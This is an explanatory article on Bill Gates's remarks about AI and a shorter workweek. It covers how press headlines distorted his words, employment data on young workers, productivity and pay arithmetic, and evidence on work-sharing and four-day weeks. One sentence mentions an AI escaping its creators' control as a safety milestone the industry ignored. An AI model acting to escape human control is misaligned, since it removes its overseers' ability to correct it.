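# Bill Gates on AI, jobs and the shortening workweek

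## What Gates has said about AI and the working week

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, ran it until 2000, left its board in 2020 and now chairs the Gates Foundation. In an August 2026 essay on AI, he acknowledged deep financial ties to the industry and wrote, as CTV News reported, that his investment profits will go to the foundation, which plans to spend its remaining $200 billion over the next two decades. This removes most of his personal financial motive, though the foundation still benefits when technology companies do well.

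Since 2023 Gates has suggested several times that AI may let people work less. Twice he gave a figure, first three days a week and then "two or three". Journalists turned this into a forecast of a two-day week within ten years. His own statements carry conditions and longer horizons that the forecast lacks, so any judgement of it depends partly on whether he ever made it.

### Optimism in 2023

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, an essay dated 11 July 2023, Gates wrote that he expected AI to mainly help people do their jobs more efficiently for the next few years, in factories as well as in offices that handle sales calls and invoices. He considered higher productivity good for society because it gives people "more time to do other things, at work and at home", but he gave no figure for working hours. He wrote that the demand for people to teach, care for patients and support the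 elderly would never go away. He thought some workers would need support and retraining, which he saw as a job for governments and businesses. He foresaw "a bumpy transition", about as big as the arrival of the personal computer but less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution.

Gates limited the essay to risks that already existed or soon would. He left out AI that could learn any subject or task, which he thought might be a decade or a century away. His calm about jobs therefore did not extend to the kind of AI that would make a two-day week conceivable. The press was already quoting him selectively. The headline of *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) quoted him as finding the outlook "not as grim as some people think" but omitted the rest of his sentence, which called it less rosy than others think.

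Gates discussed the three-day week that November on the comedian Trevor Noah's podcast *What Now?*. *Bill Gates says using AI could lead to 3-day work week*, from Fox 11 Los Angeles, quotes him most fully. Gates told Noah that "the purpose of life is not just to do jobs". If people eventually "only have to work three days a week or something, that's probably OK", he said, so long as "the machines can make all the food and the stuff". He added that change also had to come at a reasonable pace, as it did when workers left farming over generations, and that governments had to help the people who needed new skills.

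Gates also put leisure last in his order of events. He said freed labour would first go into better care for old people and smaller school classes, since "the demand for labor to do good things is still there". People would have a lot of free time only if society got beyond that point. Royle (2023), in *Bill Gates teases the possibility of a 3-day work week*, printed most of this but said Gates was predicting "a utopian world" in which machines make the food and goods, whereas on the podcast he gave those machines as a condition for the shorter week.

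### The Tonight Show and the ten-year headline

Gates made the remark behind the headlines about a two-day working week on *The Tonight Show*, Jimmy Fallon's American late-night programme, while promoting his memoir *Source Code*. An NBC photo caption in Complex's *Bill Gates Jokes About LSD Experimentation* (2025) dates the interview to Tuesday, 4 February 2025.

Grabien's *Bill Gates*, an interview clip with a transcript, records Gates's answer when Fallon asked him about the pros and cons of AI. Gates said that computing was once expensive and became in effect free, while intelligence, such as that of a great doctor or a great teacher, is still rare. But "with AI, over the next decade, that will become free, commonplace", by which he meant "great medical advice, great tutoring". He said this would relieve the shortage of doctors and mental health professionals but also bring a great deal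 of change. He wondered what would become of people's jobs and asked, "Should we, you know, just work like two or three days a week?" He liked the way AI would drive innovation, but said that whether people could shape it was "a little bit unknown", and he thought it legitimate to find the prospect a bit scary.

According to Windows Central's *Bill Gates says AI will replace humans "for most things"*, Fallon then asked whether humans would still be needed, and Gates replied, "Not for most things." He immediately qualified this. In Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates says humans will not be needed for "most things"*, he says "we'll decide" and gives baseball as his example, because nobody will want to watch computers play it. There would be "some things that we reserve for ourselves", while making things, moving things and growing food would "over time" become "basically solved problems". The baseball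 exception depends on spectators preferring to watch humans, even though a robot might well pitch better than any human.

Seven weeks later, on 27 March, Fortune published Fore (2025), *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming*. According to the full headline, this would happen "in just 10 years" because AI would replace humans "for most things". *Bill Gates*, a CNBC story carried by the Dallas television station NBC DFW, opened with a similar statement that humans would no longer be needed for most things over the next decade.

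The press assembled the forecast of a two-day week within ten years from three separate remarks, and the forecast does not appear in the transcript. Gates applied the ten years to free medical advice and tutoring. He gave no date with "not for most things", and the closest he came was "over time", which he said of manufacturing, transport and farming. Two days was the lower end of a range in a question, which he followed by saying that the outcome was uncertain. CNBC also reported in its headline that AI would replace many doctors and teachers, but Gates had talked about a shortage of doctors.

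The exchange does not support the word "coming", but the journalists can be partly defended. The question about hours came straight after the remark about the coming decade, so a viewer could fairly conclude that Gates expected jobs to start changing within it. Fore also printed the question, with its question mark, a few lines below the headline, along with the word "eventually" from 2023.

Gates's next statement does not fit the ten-year reading well. In April 2025 he appeared on Nikhil Kamath's podcast, *People by WTF*. According to Business Today (2025), he asked listeners to imagine a point "20 years from now", when AI would have spread through offices, factories and hotel housekeeping and ended shortages of doctors, teachers and factory workers. He said people would have much more free time, and said "You can retire early. You can work shorter work weeks." He did not say how many days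 people would work, and he would probably have described the 2040s differently if he expected a two-day week by 2035. Business Today's *'I want to go take a job somewhere in US'* (2025), a second report on the episode, gave the horizon as 20 to 30 years and quoted him as saying that the change would require "almost a philosophical rethink".

By that summer, Gates had returned to roughly his 2023 position. In remarks Coacci (2025) reported for Fortune, he said that higher productivity could free people to have smaller class sizes "or have longer vacations", and called this "not a bad thing".

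### From optimism to alarm in 2026

In his annual letter of January 2026, "Optimism with Footnotes", which Pringle (2026) reproduced in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, Gates included the job market among the caveats to his optimism. He wrote that AI would allow "far more goods and services with less labor" and that "in a mathematical sense" it should be possible to share the benefits so that everyone gains. As AI delivered on its potential, "we could reduce the work week", or even keep AI out of some areas. He now presented a shorter week as one of several policy options that society might choose. He urged governments to use 2026 to prepare by finding policies to spread the wealth and by dealing with "the important role jobs play in our society". He had earlier stressed to Noah that there is more to life than a job, but in the letter he worried about what people lose without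 one.

The August essay, Gates (2026), *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, is darker still. Gates wrote that AI will be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quoted two of the essay's bleakest lines: "many jobs will disappear forever" and "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era." Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) described the warning as strikingly sober for one of technology's leading optimists. Gates went further in an interview with The New York Times, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He told the paper, reluctantly, that innovation had reached the point where it "may be a net negative".

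In 2023 Gates opposed even a temporary halt to new AI developments because he thought criminals would not observe one. In August 2026, Gizmodo reported, he wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect to see one. He also now considered the decline of farm work, which had reassured him when he talked to Noah, a misleading comparison. He gave the Times two reasons for speaking out. The first was that AI had improved far beyond his expectations, above all in programming, the subject he knows best, where he considered Anthropic's Claude Code better than he is in a meaningful sense. The second was that the industry had ignored milestones it once said would call for more caution, such as an AI escaping its creators' control.

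Despite his concerns, Gates told GeekWire that AI will do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce. When the interviewer asked whether he was still an optimist, he answered only that pessimism isn't helpful.

In the same interview, Gates proposed new taxes on AI and robots and reserving some work for people. He had been discussing with Anthropic's chatbot Claude how to raise the reserved share to 40 per cent. GeekWire summarised shorter workdays and earlier retirement as ways to spread around the work that remained. Economists call this work-sharing, which means cutting each person's hours so that the same amount of work employs more people. In the 2023 podcast, Gates had tied a three-day week to machines making everyone comfortable, but now the reason for working less was that there might not be enough work to go round.

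### Three claims inside one forecast

The two-day headline bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately, and Gates has not backed them equally.

One of Gates's claims is that AI and robots will be able to do most of the work that people now do. He has said this with little hedging since the Fallon interview, and in the January letter he wrote that "there is no upper limit on how intelligent AIs will get".

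Another claim is that employers will then need far less human labour. This does not follow from AI's capability alone, because labour demand, the amount of human work employers want to buy at a given wage, also depends on what machines cost, what customers prefer and how much more they buy when prices fall. Baseball players, for example, keep their jobs because customers prefer to watch humans play. In his January letter, Gates writes that AI makes software developers at least twice as efficient, so code becomes cheaper and people want more of it. If efficiency doubles and people want more than twice as much code, there is more work for developers. In 2023 Gates thought that teaching and care would keep labour demand up, but by August 2026 he expected permanent job losses across much of the economy.

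The remaining claim, that people will take the gain as free time, is the only one that is about the working week, and on this Gates has never made a prediction. His phrases were "probably OK", "should we", "you can" and "we could". The caution is justified, as a little arithmetic shows. Average hours per worker equal total output divided by productivity and by the number of people in work:

h = Y ÷ (P × N)

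where h is hours per worker, Y is output, P is productivity and N is the number of workers. Suppose productivity rises two and a half times. If output and employment stay where they are, a five-day week shrinks to two days. To get there in ten years, productivity would have to grow by about 9.6 per cent a year; over the twenty years that Gates mentioned to Kamath, by about 4.7 per cent. But the equation balances just as well if everyone goes on working five days and the economy produces two and a half times as much. It also balances if output stays the same and two workers in five keep a full week, while the other three have no work at all.

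## Will AI remove most of the need for human work?

Labour demand will determine whether three workers in five could end up with no work at all, and it has held up so far. American payroll records up to June 2026 show no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI, but they show young people falling behind in the occupations where AI can do the most. Gates expects losses like these to spread through the economy and become permanent. The economists who disagree with him mostly accept that AI will take over many tasks, but they doubt that it will do so reliably any time soon, or that people will then run out of other work.

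### Gates's argument

Gates no longer finds the shift away from farm work reassuring, because the office jobs that replaced it required human thinking. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint of his August 2026 essay, he writes that this time "the technology can substitute for human cognition". If so, displaced workers would not be able to move into office jobs as farm workers did.

He also expects AI to spread faster than earlier inventions. According to the summary in Criminal Law Library Blog's *Bill Gates on the Turbulent AI Era*, AI runs on devices and networks people already have and takes instructions in ordinary language, so nobody has to learn specialised computer skills first.

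Competition then leaves firms little choice but to adopt AI. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, a longer set of extracts from the essay, Gates (2026) describes a vicious circle in which one company adopts AI and robots and uses the savings to cut its prices, and its competitors have to follow. If the established firms refuse, start-ups will adopt the technology instead.

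For a while, people will still have a role in checking AI's work. Gates thinks the biggest change will come when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because companies will then be able to remove the human supervisor and will have a strong financial reason to do so. He believes researchers are quickly solving the reliability problem by building models that check their own work.

Among office jobs, Gates considers entry-level and mid-level ones most at risk, starting with sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work. He expects physical work to be affected later, with "smart" robots starting to compete with people at some tasks in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. He imagines a $20-an-hour worker losing a job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. He expects new jobs to appear, but most will require skills that take years to learn. Axios reported that,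 without intervention, he expects far fewer new jobs than there are people employed today.

In the essay, Gates is more cautious about the size of the job losses than he was when he said "not for most things". He compares them with American unemployment in 1933, which was about 25 per cent, and writes that unemployment from AI may not reach that level. An economy with unemployment that high is in deep trouble, but three-quarters of its workers still have jobs. He worries more that these losses would not go away when the economy recovered, whereas those of the 1930s eventually did.

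### When automation creates jobs

Gates relies on falling prices to force every firm to automate, but falling prices also bring in customers. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's School of Law, used this point to answer Gates in 2017, after Gates had proposed a robot tax and predicted that robots would replace large numbers of workers within 20 years. In *Bill Gates Is Wrong That Robots and Automation Are Killing Jobs*, Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) agree that computers will automate a lot of work, but argue that demand, not technology, decides whether employment rises or falls.

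Their main example is cloth. Between 1810 and 1910 machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of American textile workers grew, because cloth became cheap and each person bought ten times as much. Once people had full wardrobes, lower prices no longer raised sales by much, and further automation cut cotton textile jobs from 400,000 in the 1950s to 16,000. Bessen thought that services in 2017 were still at the early stage, when automation adds jobs. Cash machines had reduced the average urban bank branch from 20 employees to 13. Because branches were cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers grew by 2 per cent a year from 2000. The number of cashiers also grew after bar-code scanners arrived, as did the number of paralegals after software began searching legal documents.

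Gates's software example, in which demand had to double to keep up with doubled efficiency, follows a general rule. If machines take over a share s of the labour in each unit of output, employment holds steady only when sales grow by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

If bank branches go from 20 employees to 13, keeping total employment steady requires about 54 per cent more branches. If the labour needed to make a given amount of cloth falls by 98 per cent, it requires fifty times as much cloth, and buying ten times as much per person supplies only a fifth of that. Much of the rest came from population growth, since the United States had nearly thirteen times as many people in 1910 as in 1810. Leaving foreign trade aside, the labour that went into cloth per inhabitant fell by about four-fifths over that century, even though the industry was hiring. Most people found work because other industries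 grew.

When s reaches 1, no increase in sales can save the job. In all of Bessen's examples, people still had something to do, such as serving customers at the till or reading the documents that the software found. His reply is therefore a strong one to the claim that competitive automation must destroy jobs, but it weakens once the human checker's work is automated too. Gates accepts the mechanism where people keep a task, but in the August essay he expects it only to limit job losses among software engineers, and only while people remain better at some of the work, such as design.

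Research by David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Neil Thompson suggests that Gates's list of vulnerable occupations is a poor guide to which jobs will shrink, though it does not discuss Gates. Their paper *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over from about 1980. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their numbers fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their numbers grew by 175 per cent.

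The difference lies in which tasks the machines took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic and left the difficult reconciliations to people, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the pricing and tracking that had required training, leaving counting and shelving, which most people can do. Autor and Thompson tested this idea on 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured how much expertise each job required by the specialised vocabulary in its task descriptions. A rise of one standard deviation in required expertise was associated with 18 per cent higher wages, while employment tended to fall as required expertise rose.

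Paralegals, who are on Gates's list, might thus become fewer and better paid if AI takes over the simple paperwork, or more numerous and worse paid if it takes over the legal reasoning. Autor and Thompson also reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only so much new expertise for people to master. American statistical agencies did not recognise web design as an occupation before 1990, or data science before 2018.

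They warn, however, that new expertise usually benefits different people from those who lost out, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. They also agree with Gates that AI differs from older machines. Earlier computers could only follow rules that somebody had written down, so they could not do the many tasks that people know how to do but cannot explain. AI learns such tasks from examples. One of the two futures they consider is therefore close to his, with machines making human expertise economically worthless.

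### Reliability, adoption and wages

In *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Tawil (2026) reduces the wider dispute to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how strong job creation will be. Gates expects reliable AI soon and weak job creation, which puts him close to the people Tawil calls "the alarmed", who expect reliable AI within five to ten years. "The patient", among whom Tawil counts the economist Daron Acemoglu, expect it to take more than ten years. Autor is one of "the excited", who expect strong job creation, although he sees it as something good policy could achieve rather than as a forecast. Bessen's 2017 argument also fits this group.

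Reliability matters so much because checking AI's output takes human work. If a model gets 99 of 100 cases right but nobody knows which one is wrong, a person may still have to look at all 100. Employment could therefore hold up for years while errors remain, then drop quickly once firms trust the output enough to stop checking it. Healthy employment figures today are thus only weak evidence against Gates's prediction.

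The test results that Tawil collected in spring 2026 were mixed. Expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a human's 83 per cent of the time on office tasks that took professionals an average of seven hours. The best system matched the human standard on only 4.17 per cent of freelance projects lasting several days. Systems have improved a great deal since. Tawil also cited the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 as a sign of AI's limits, but in November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a perfect score by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for the company's models.

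A better argument for expecting gradual change is that organisations adapt slowly. Factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity. As Gates points out, an office worker may already own a device that runs AI, but the employer still has to connect AI to old computer systems, settle who is liable for its mistakes and comply with licensing rules in fields such as medicine and law. Gates answers that start-ups without old systems will undercut the firms that have them. His answer is most convincing for industries that are easy to enter, and less so for hospitals or banks.

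Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics, was sceptical about the size of the gains as well as their speed. In 2024 he wrote that neither economic theory nor the data supported "exuberant forecasts" of extraordinary productivity benefits arriving soon. He was writing about the AI of that year, which today's models far exceed, and was not responding to Gates. In April 2026, Tawil still counted him among those who were patient about the gains.

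Anton Korinek, another economist writing independently of Gates, considers what would happen if developers built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any mental work. In a passage that Tawil quotes, he predicts that workers would not eventually benefit as they did from the Industrial Revolution, and that labour could become "optional for the economy".

In such a world wages could fall even if jobs remained. An employer who can rent a robot for $10 an hour has no reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, so Gates's $20-an-hour worker could keep the job only by accepting half the pay. As robots became cheaper, the most a person could earn competing with them would fall too. Matthew Barnett, a start-up founder whom Tawil also quotes, guesses that there is roughly a one-in-three chance of wages crashing below subsistence within 20 years. Counting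 jobs is therefore not enough, because people could all have work and still be unable to live on their pay, let alone cut their week to three days.

### What the jobs data show

Few American workers report having lost a job to AI so far. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026 whether this had happened to them since 2023. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 per cent said yes, while 9 per cent reported a promotion or advancement that they linked to AI. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers often cannot know why an employer let them go. The question also misses anyone a company never hired in the first place.

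Payroll records can show when firms hire fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. The records covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent.

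Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. The shortfall arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost jobs. The declines were largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

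Nearly half of the 19 per cent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a less exposed occupation widens the gap twice, by lowering one figure and raising the other. Overall employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent, although it grew in every older age group. Some of the gap may therefore reflect young people entering different occupations, which harms them, but less than having no work would.

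It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, point out that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. AI is probably part of the explanation, since there is no obvious reason for interest rates or remote work to hit young workers hardest in jobs that people use AI to automate.

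Anil Gupta, a professor of strategy at the University of Maryland, answered Gates in August 2026 and denied that young workers were suffering most. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business's *Smith’s Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates’ AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (2026), American employers advertised 4.2 million new jobs in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 4.0 million in the last quarter of 2019. The share of advertisements aimed at recent graduates, with up to one year of experience, rose from 11.7 per cent in late 2022 to 12.6 per cent in late 2025. Gupta argued that young people know AI better than mid-career staff and cost less to employ.

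Gupta and the Stanford researchers agree that AI has not caused economy-wide displacement, and their findings on the young can both be true. Gupta counted advertisements for recent graduates across all occupations, while the Stanford team compared young people's employment in more and less exposed occupations. Openings in nursing or hotels can raise Gupta's count even as software firms hire fewer beginners. Advertisements also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Payroll records are the better source for measuring what has happened to young workers.

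Gupta's job-posting data also stop at the end of 2025, before the 2026 advances that alarmed Gates, so they do not cover employers' response to those advances. Timing does not explain the whole difference, because the Stanford gap was already 15 per cent in mid-2025. Gupta did cite one newer figure, an unemployment rate of 4.1 per cent in July 2026, down from 4.4 per cent in March. That counts against a general collapse in hiring, but a national rate is a poor measure of conditions in one small age group.

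In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026), economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, quote Gates's worry about young people facing fewer entry-level openings and examine official household survey data for June to August 2026. They chose the summer because unemployment among new graduates is especially high then, and 2026 because it may be the first year workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Unemployment among new graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026.

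This fits the Stanford results if graduates who don't get jobs exposed to AI are finding other work, because anyone with any job counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence linking unemployment in 2026 to whether an occupation allows remote work. People do most remote work on a computer, where AI can most easily replace them, but employers may have other reasons for hiring fewer remote staff.

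## Would the gains become a shorter week?

If AI makes work far more productive and most people keep their jobs, whether they work fewer days will depend on who receives the gain and whether the recipients would rather have more time or more money. This section starts with the arithmetic to show which versions of the forecast are possible.

### How much productivity a shorter week needs

A worker who drops from five days to four must produce a quarter more per hour to keep the same weekly output. The table gives the same calculation for shorter weeks.

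| Working week | Productivity needed | Yearly growth to get there in 10 years | Yearly growth to get there in 20 years | Years needed at 2.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 1.25 times today's | 2.3% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 3 days | 1.67 times today's | 5.2% | 2.6% | 25 |
| 2 days | 2.5 times today's | 9.6% | 4.7% | 44 |

The last column uses the current American rate of productivity growth, which was 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This rate is ordinary. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the same average annual growth since late 2019 and since 1947, though only 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019.

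Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports faster growth in the latest quarter, at an annualised 3.6 per cent, although manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3 per cent. Quarterly figures vary a great deal, and the previous one was 1.4 per cent. Even if growth stayed at 3.6 per cent, a three-day week would take about 14 years and a two-day week about 26. A four-day week in roughly a decade needs no acceleration, but a two-day week in ten years would need productivity to grow more than four times as fast as its current trend.

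The table's figures also depend on people taking the whole gain as time off, which Americans have not done in the past. Productivity has grown 2.1 per cent a year since 1947, a fivefold rise in total, so a worker today could match a 1947 worker's weekly output in about one day. Full-time employees still work five days, which suggests that slow productivity growth is not the main reason the week is still long.

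### Whether pay would hold up

Producing as much in four days as in five does not guarantee the same pay packet. For an average worker,

weekly pay = labour share × output per hour × hours

where the labour share is the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. If output per hour rises by 25 per cent and hours fall by 20 per cent, the last two terms cancel out and weekly pay depends on the labour share alone. Workers keep their income only if hourly pay also rises by 25 per cent. If it rises by half as much, they lose 10 per cent of their weekly pay, and if it does not rise at all they lose 20 per cent.

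Recent American figures give some reason to worry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Productivity rose by 2.2 per cent over the preceding year, but hourly pay and benefits, adjusted for consumer prices, fell by 0.1 per cent. Someone who cut their hours in line with that productivity gain would have earned a little over 2 per cent less in real terms. One year doesn't establish a trend, though, and workers in the wider business sector received most of the gain in 2024 and 2025, when real hourly pay rose by 2.4 and 1.7 per cent and productivity by 3.0 and 2.2 per cent.

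Whether a three-day week is the kind Gates described to Trevor Noah also depends on pay. If a worker on $20 an hour goes from five eight-hour days to three because the employer has cut shifts, weekly pay falls from $800 to $480, and the worker is in involuntary part-time work. Hourly pay would have to rise to $33.33 to keep weekly pay at $800. Average hours fall equally in both cases, so a fall in the average would not by itself show that the optimistic forecast was right. Changes in weekly pay and the number of part-timers who wanted more hours would also matter.

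### Keynes's forecast and what people did instead

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people would work about 15 hours a week. He was broadly right about living standards, but with four years to go, full-time workers work more than twice the hours he expected.

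In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) examined records from 25 countries going back to 1870 and found that hours worked per person fell by a little under half a per cent a year. At that pace, hours halve in about 150 years. They judge that Keynes was right that hours would fall but "wildly off quantitatively".

Their explanation rests on two opposing effects of higher pay. When a worker's hourly pay doubles from $20 to $40, an hour off costs twice as much in lost earnings, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the worker can also now earn the old weekly income in half the time, and people who are better off tend to want more of most things, including leisure. This is the income effect. If the two effects were equally strong, hours would stay the same as pay rose. Boppart and Krusell argue that the income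 effect has been slightly stronger, which would make hours fall slowly and steadily.

In their model, when productivity is multiplied by g, hours are multiplied by

g^(−ν)

and consumption by g^(1−ν), where ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. With productivity growing by 2 per cent a year and hours falling by 0.4 per cent, which is close to the historical record, ν is about 0.2. People have then taken roughly a fifth of the gain as time and the rest as goods and services.

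Past behavior implies a much longer week than the table does. If productivity rose two and a half times, enough for Gates's two-day week at current output, people who behaved as in the past would work about 4.2 days a week and consume about twice as much. They would not choose a two-day week until productivity had risen nearly a hundredfold.

Hours per American worker fell by about 0.3 per cent a year between 1830 and 2015, and by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1970. Hours per American of working age showed no net fall between 1950 and 2013, which Boppart and Krusell trace to a steep rise in the share of people with jobs. In Britain, total hours stopped falling around 1980.

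The hundredfold figure is not a forecast. The model treats the population as one household that freely chooses its hours, but in many countries unions and legislation also shortened the week. It also assumes that pay keeps up with productivity. If the gains from AI went mainly to the owners of the machines, most workers' incomes would rise little, giving them little extra reason to cut their hours. Historically, people who got richer have mostly bought more things, so a two-day week would need either a large change in tastes or a policy to bring it about.

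### The case for a four-day week

Advocates of a shorter week usually ask for four days. Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel-winning labour economist at the London School of Economics, said in April 2023 that AI could raise productivity enough to make moving to a four-day week easy. This was seven months before Gates first mentioned three days. Pissarides described the move as a possibility, and at the growth rates in the table it is plausible.

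Anil Gupta, the strategy professor who disputes Gates's warnings about jobs, answers him by name. The Robert H. Smith School of Business reports that Gupta points out that the typical week was six days until the Second World War and argues that it can shrink again. He says that going from five days to four could offset AI replacing 20 per cent of human work. This is work-sharing, and the arithmetic is correct. A firm whose 100 employees each work five days a week gets 500 days of work. If AI takes over a fifth of that, 400 days remain, or four for each employee.

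The firm could instead dismiss 20 people and keep the other 80 on five days, which would cut its wage bill by a fifth. A four-day week at full pay would leave the wage bill unchanged, and the firm would also have to pay for the AI. Gates's argument about competition applies here, because a rival that dismissed workers could undercut a firm that shortened hours. Individual employers might still shorten the week to attract staff, but protecting jobs across the economy would probably require a law or an industry-wide agreement that also binds competitors.

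Gupta's sum also treats all work as interchangeable. If AI took over most of customer support and very little of nursing, a four-day week for everyone would leave hospitals short of nurses, and the support staff could not fill the gap without years of training.

Gupta cites promising early results from four-day schedules but gives no data. *Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, by Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025), describes the largest trial, which covered 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations first spent several weeks reorganising their work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings, and then shortened the week for six months without reducing pay. The researchers surveyed employees before and after, and compared them with 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours.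 Burnout fell in the trial group, while job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved. Employees at the comparison companies showed no similar change, and people whose own hours fell the most reported the largest benefits.

This is good evidence that people like a shorter week at full pay and feel better for it, but weaker evidence that most employers could afford one. The organisations volunteered, presumably because they expected the schedule to suit them, and the researchers did not assign it at random. Employees reported their own well-being and knew that a good result might make the extra day off permanent. Six months is also too short to tell whether employees would keep up the extra effort of fitting five days' work into four. A company that frees a fifth of its time by cutting pointless meetings can do so only once, so the trial offers little guidance on a three-day or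 two-day week.

### What happened in France and Germany

France and Germany have tried shortening the week for whole industries, partly to create jobs. From 1985, West German unions negotiated shorter standard hours, industry by industry. In *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, the economist Jennifer Hunt (1999) found that people worked less and that hourly wages rose enough to roughly preserve their monthly pay, but employment did not grow and may have fallen.

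The French evidence is no more encouraging. The government cut the standard week from 40 hours to 39 in 1982. Crépon and Kramarz (2002), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39*, found that people who had been working 40 hours were more likely to lose their jobs than people already on shorter hours. Estevão and Sá (2008), in *The 35-Hour Workweek in France*, studied the later move to 35 hours by comparing large firms, which had to comply first, with small ones. They found more movement between jobs but no clear gain in total employment.

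Labour costs are the likely reason. Going from 39 hours to 35 on the same weekly pay raises the cost of each hour by about 11 per cent, which gives employers a reason to hire fewer people or buy more machines. Economists often object to work-sharing because it treats the amount of work as fixed, a mistake they call the lump-of-labour fallacy. Raising the cost of labour can reduce that amount.

This is a strong objection to shortening hours to save jobs, but a weaker one to shortening the week once productivity has risen enough to make up for the lost hours. If output per hour and hourly pay both rise by 25 per cent, the labour cost of each product stays the same, and the employer has no new reason to dismiss anyone. The French and German cuts were not responses to a productivity rise of that size, so they are a poor test of the world Gates describes. They do give reason for caution about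 moving to a shorter week before the gains arrive.

### What people do with the time AI saves

Several groups of researchers have checked whether AI is already shortening hours, though none was responding to Gates. The most reliable figures come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and law, to official records of pay and hours. It compared workers who adopted chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after the tools appeared.

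The two economists found no effect on earnings or recorded hours up to December 2024, and they could rule out an average change of more than 2 per cent. This held even for people who used chatbots daily. Among users, 85 per cent said they put the time they saved into other tasks. The savings were small anyway, averaging 3 per cent in an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025).

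Official records don't show what people do quietly within their contracted hours. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) examines this through a survey of 5,512 South Korean workers for the Bank of Korea. People who had used AI in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between time saved and output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, doing the same work with more slack in the day.

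When the choice was left to them, these Korean workers took free time instead of producing more, which fits the optimistic forecast better than anything in the Danish data. Salaried employees with a fixed workload earn nothing extra by doing more. But this slack is much less than a day off, and it may last only until managers notice it and raise their targets. The figures are also workers' own estimates, and about half of the users reported saving practically no time.

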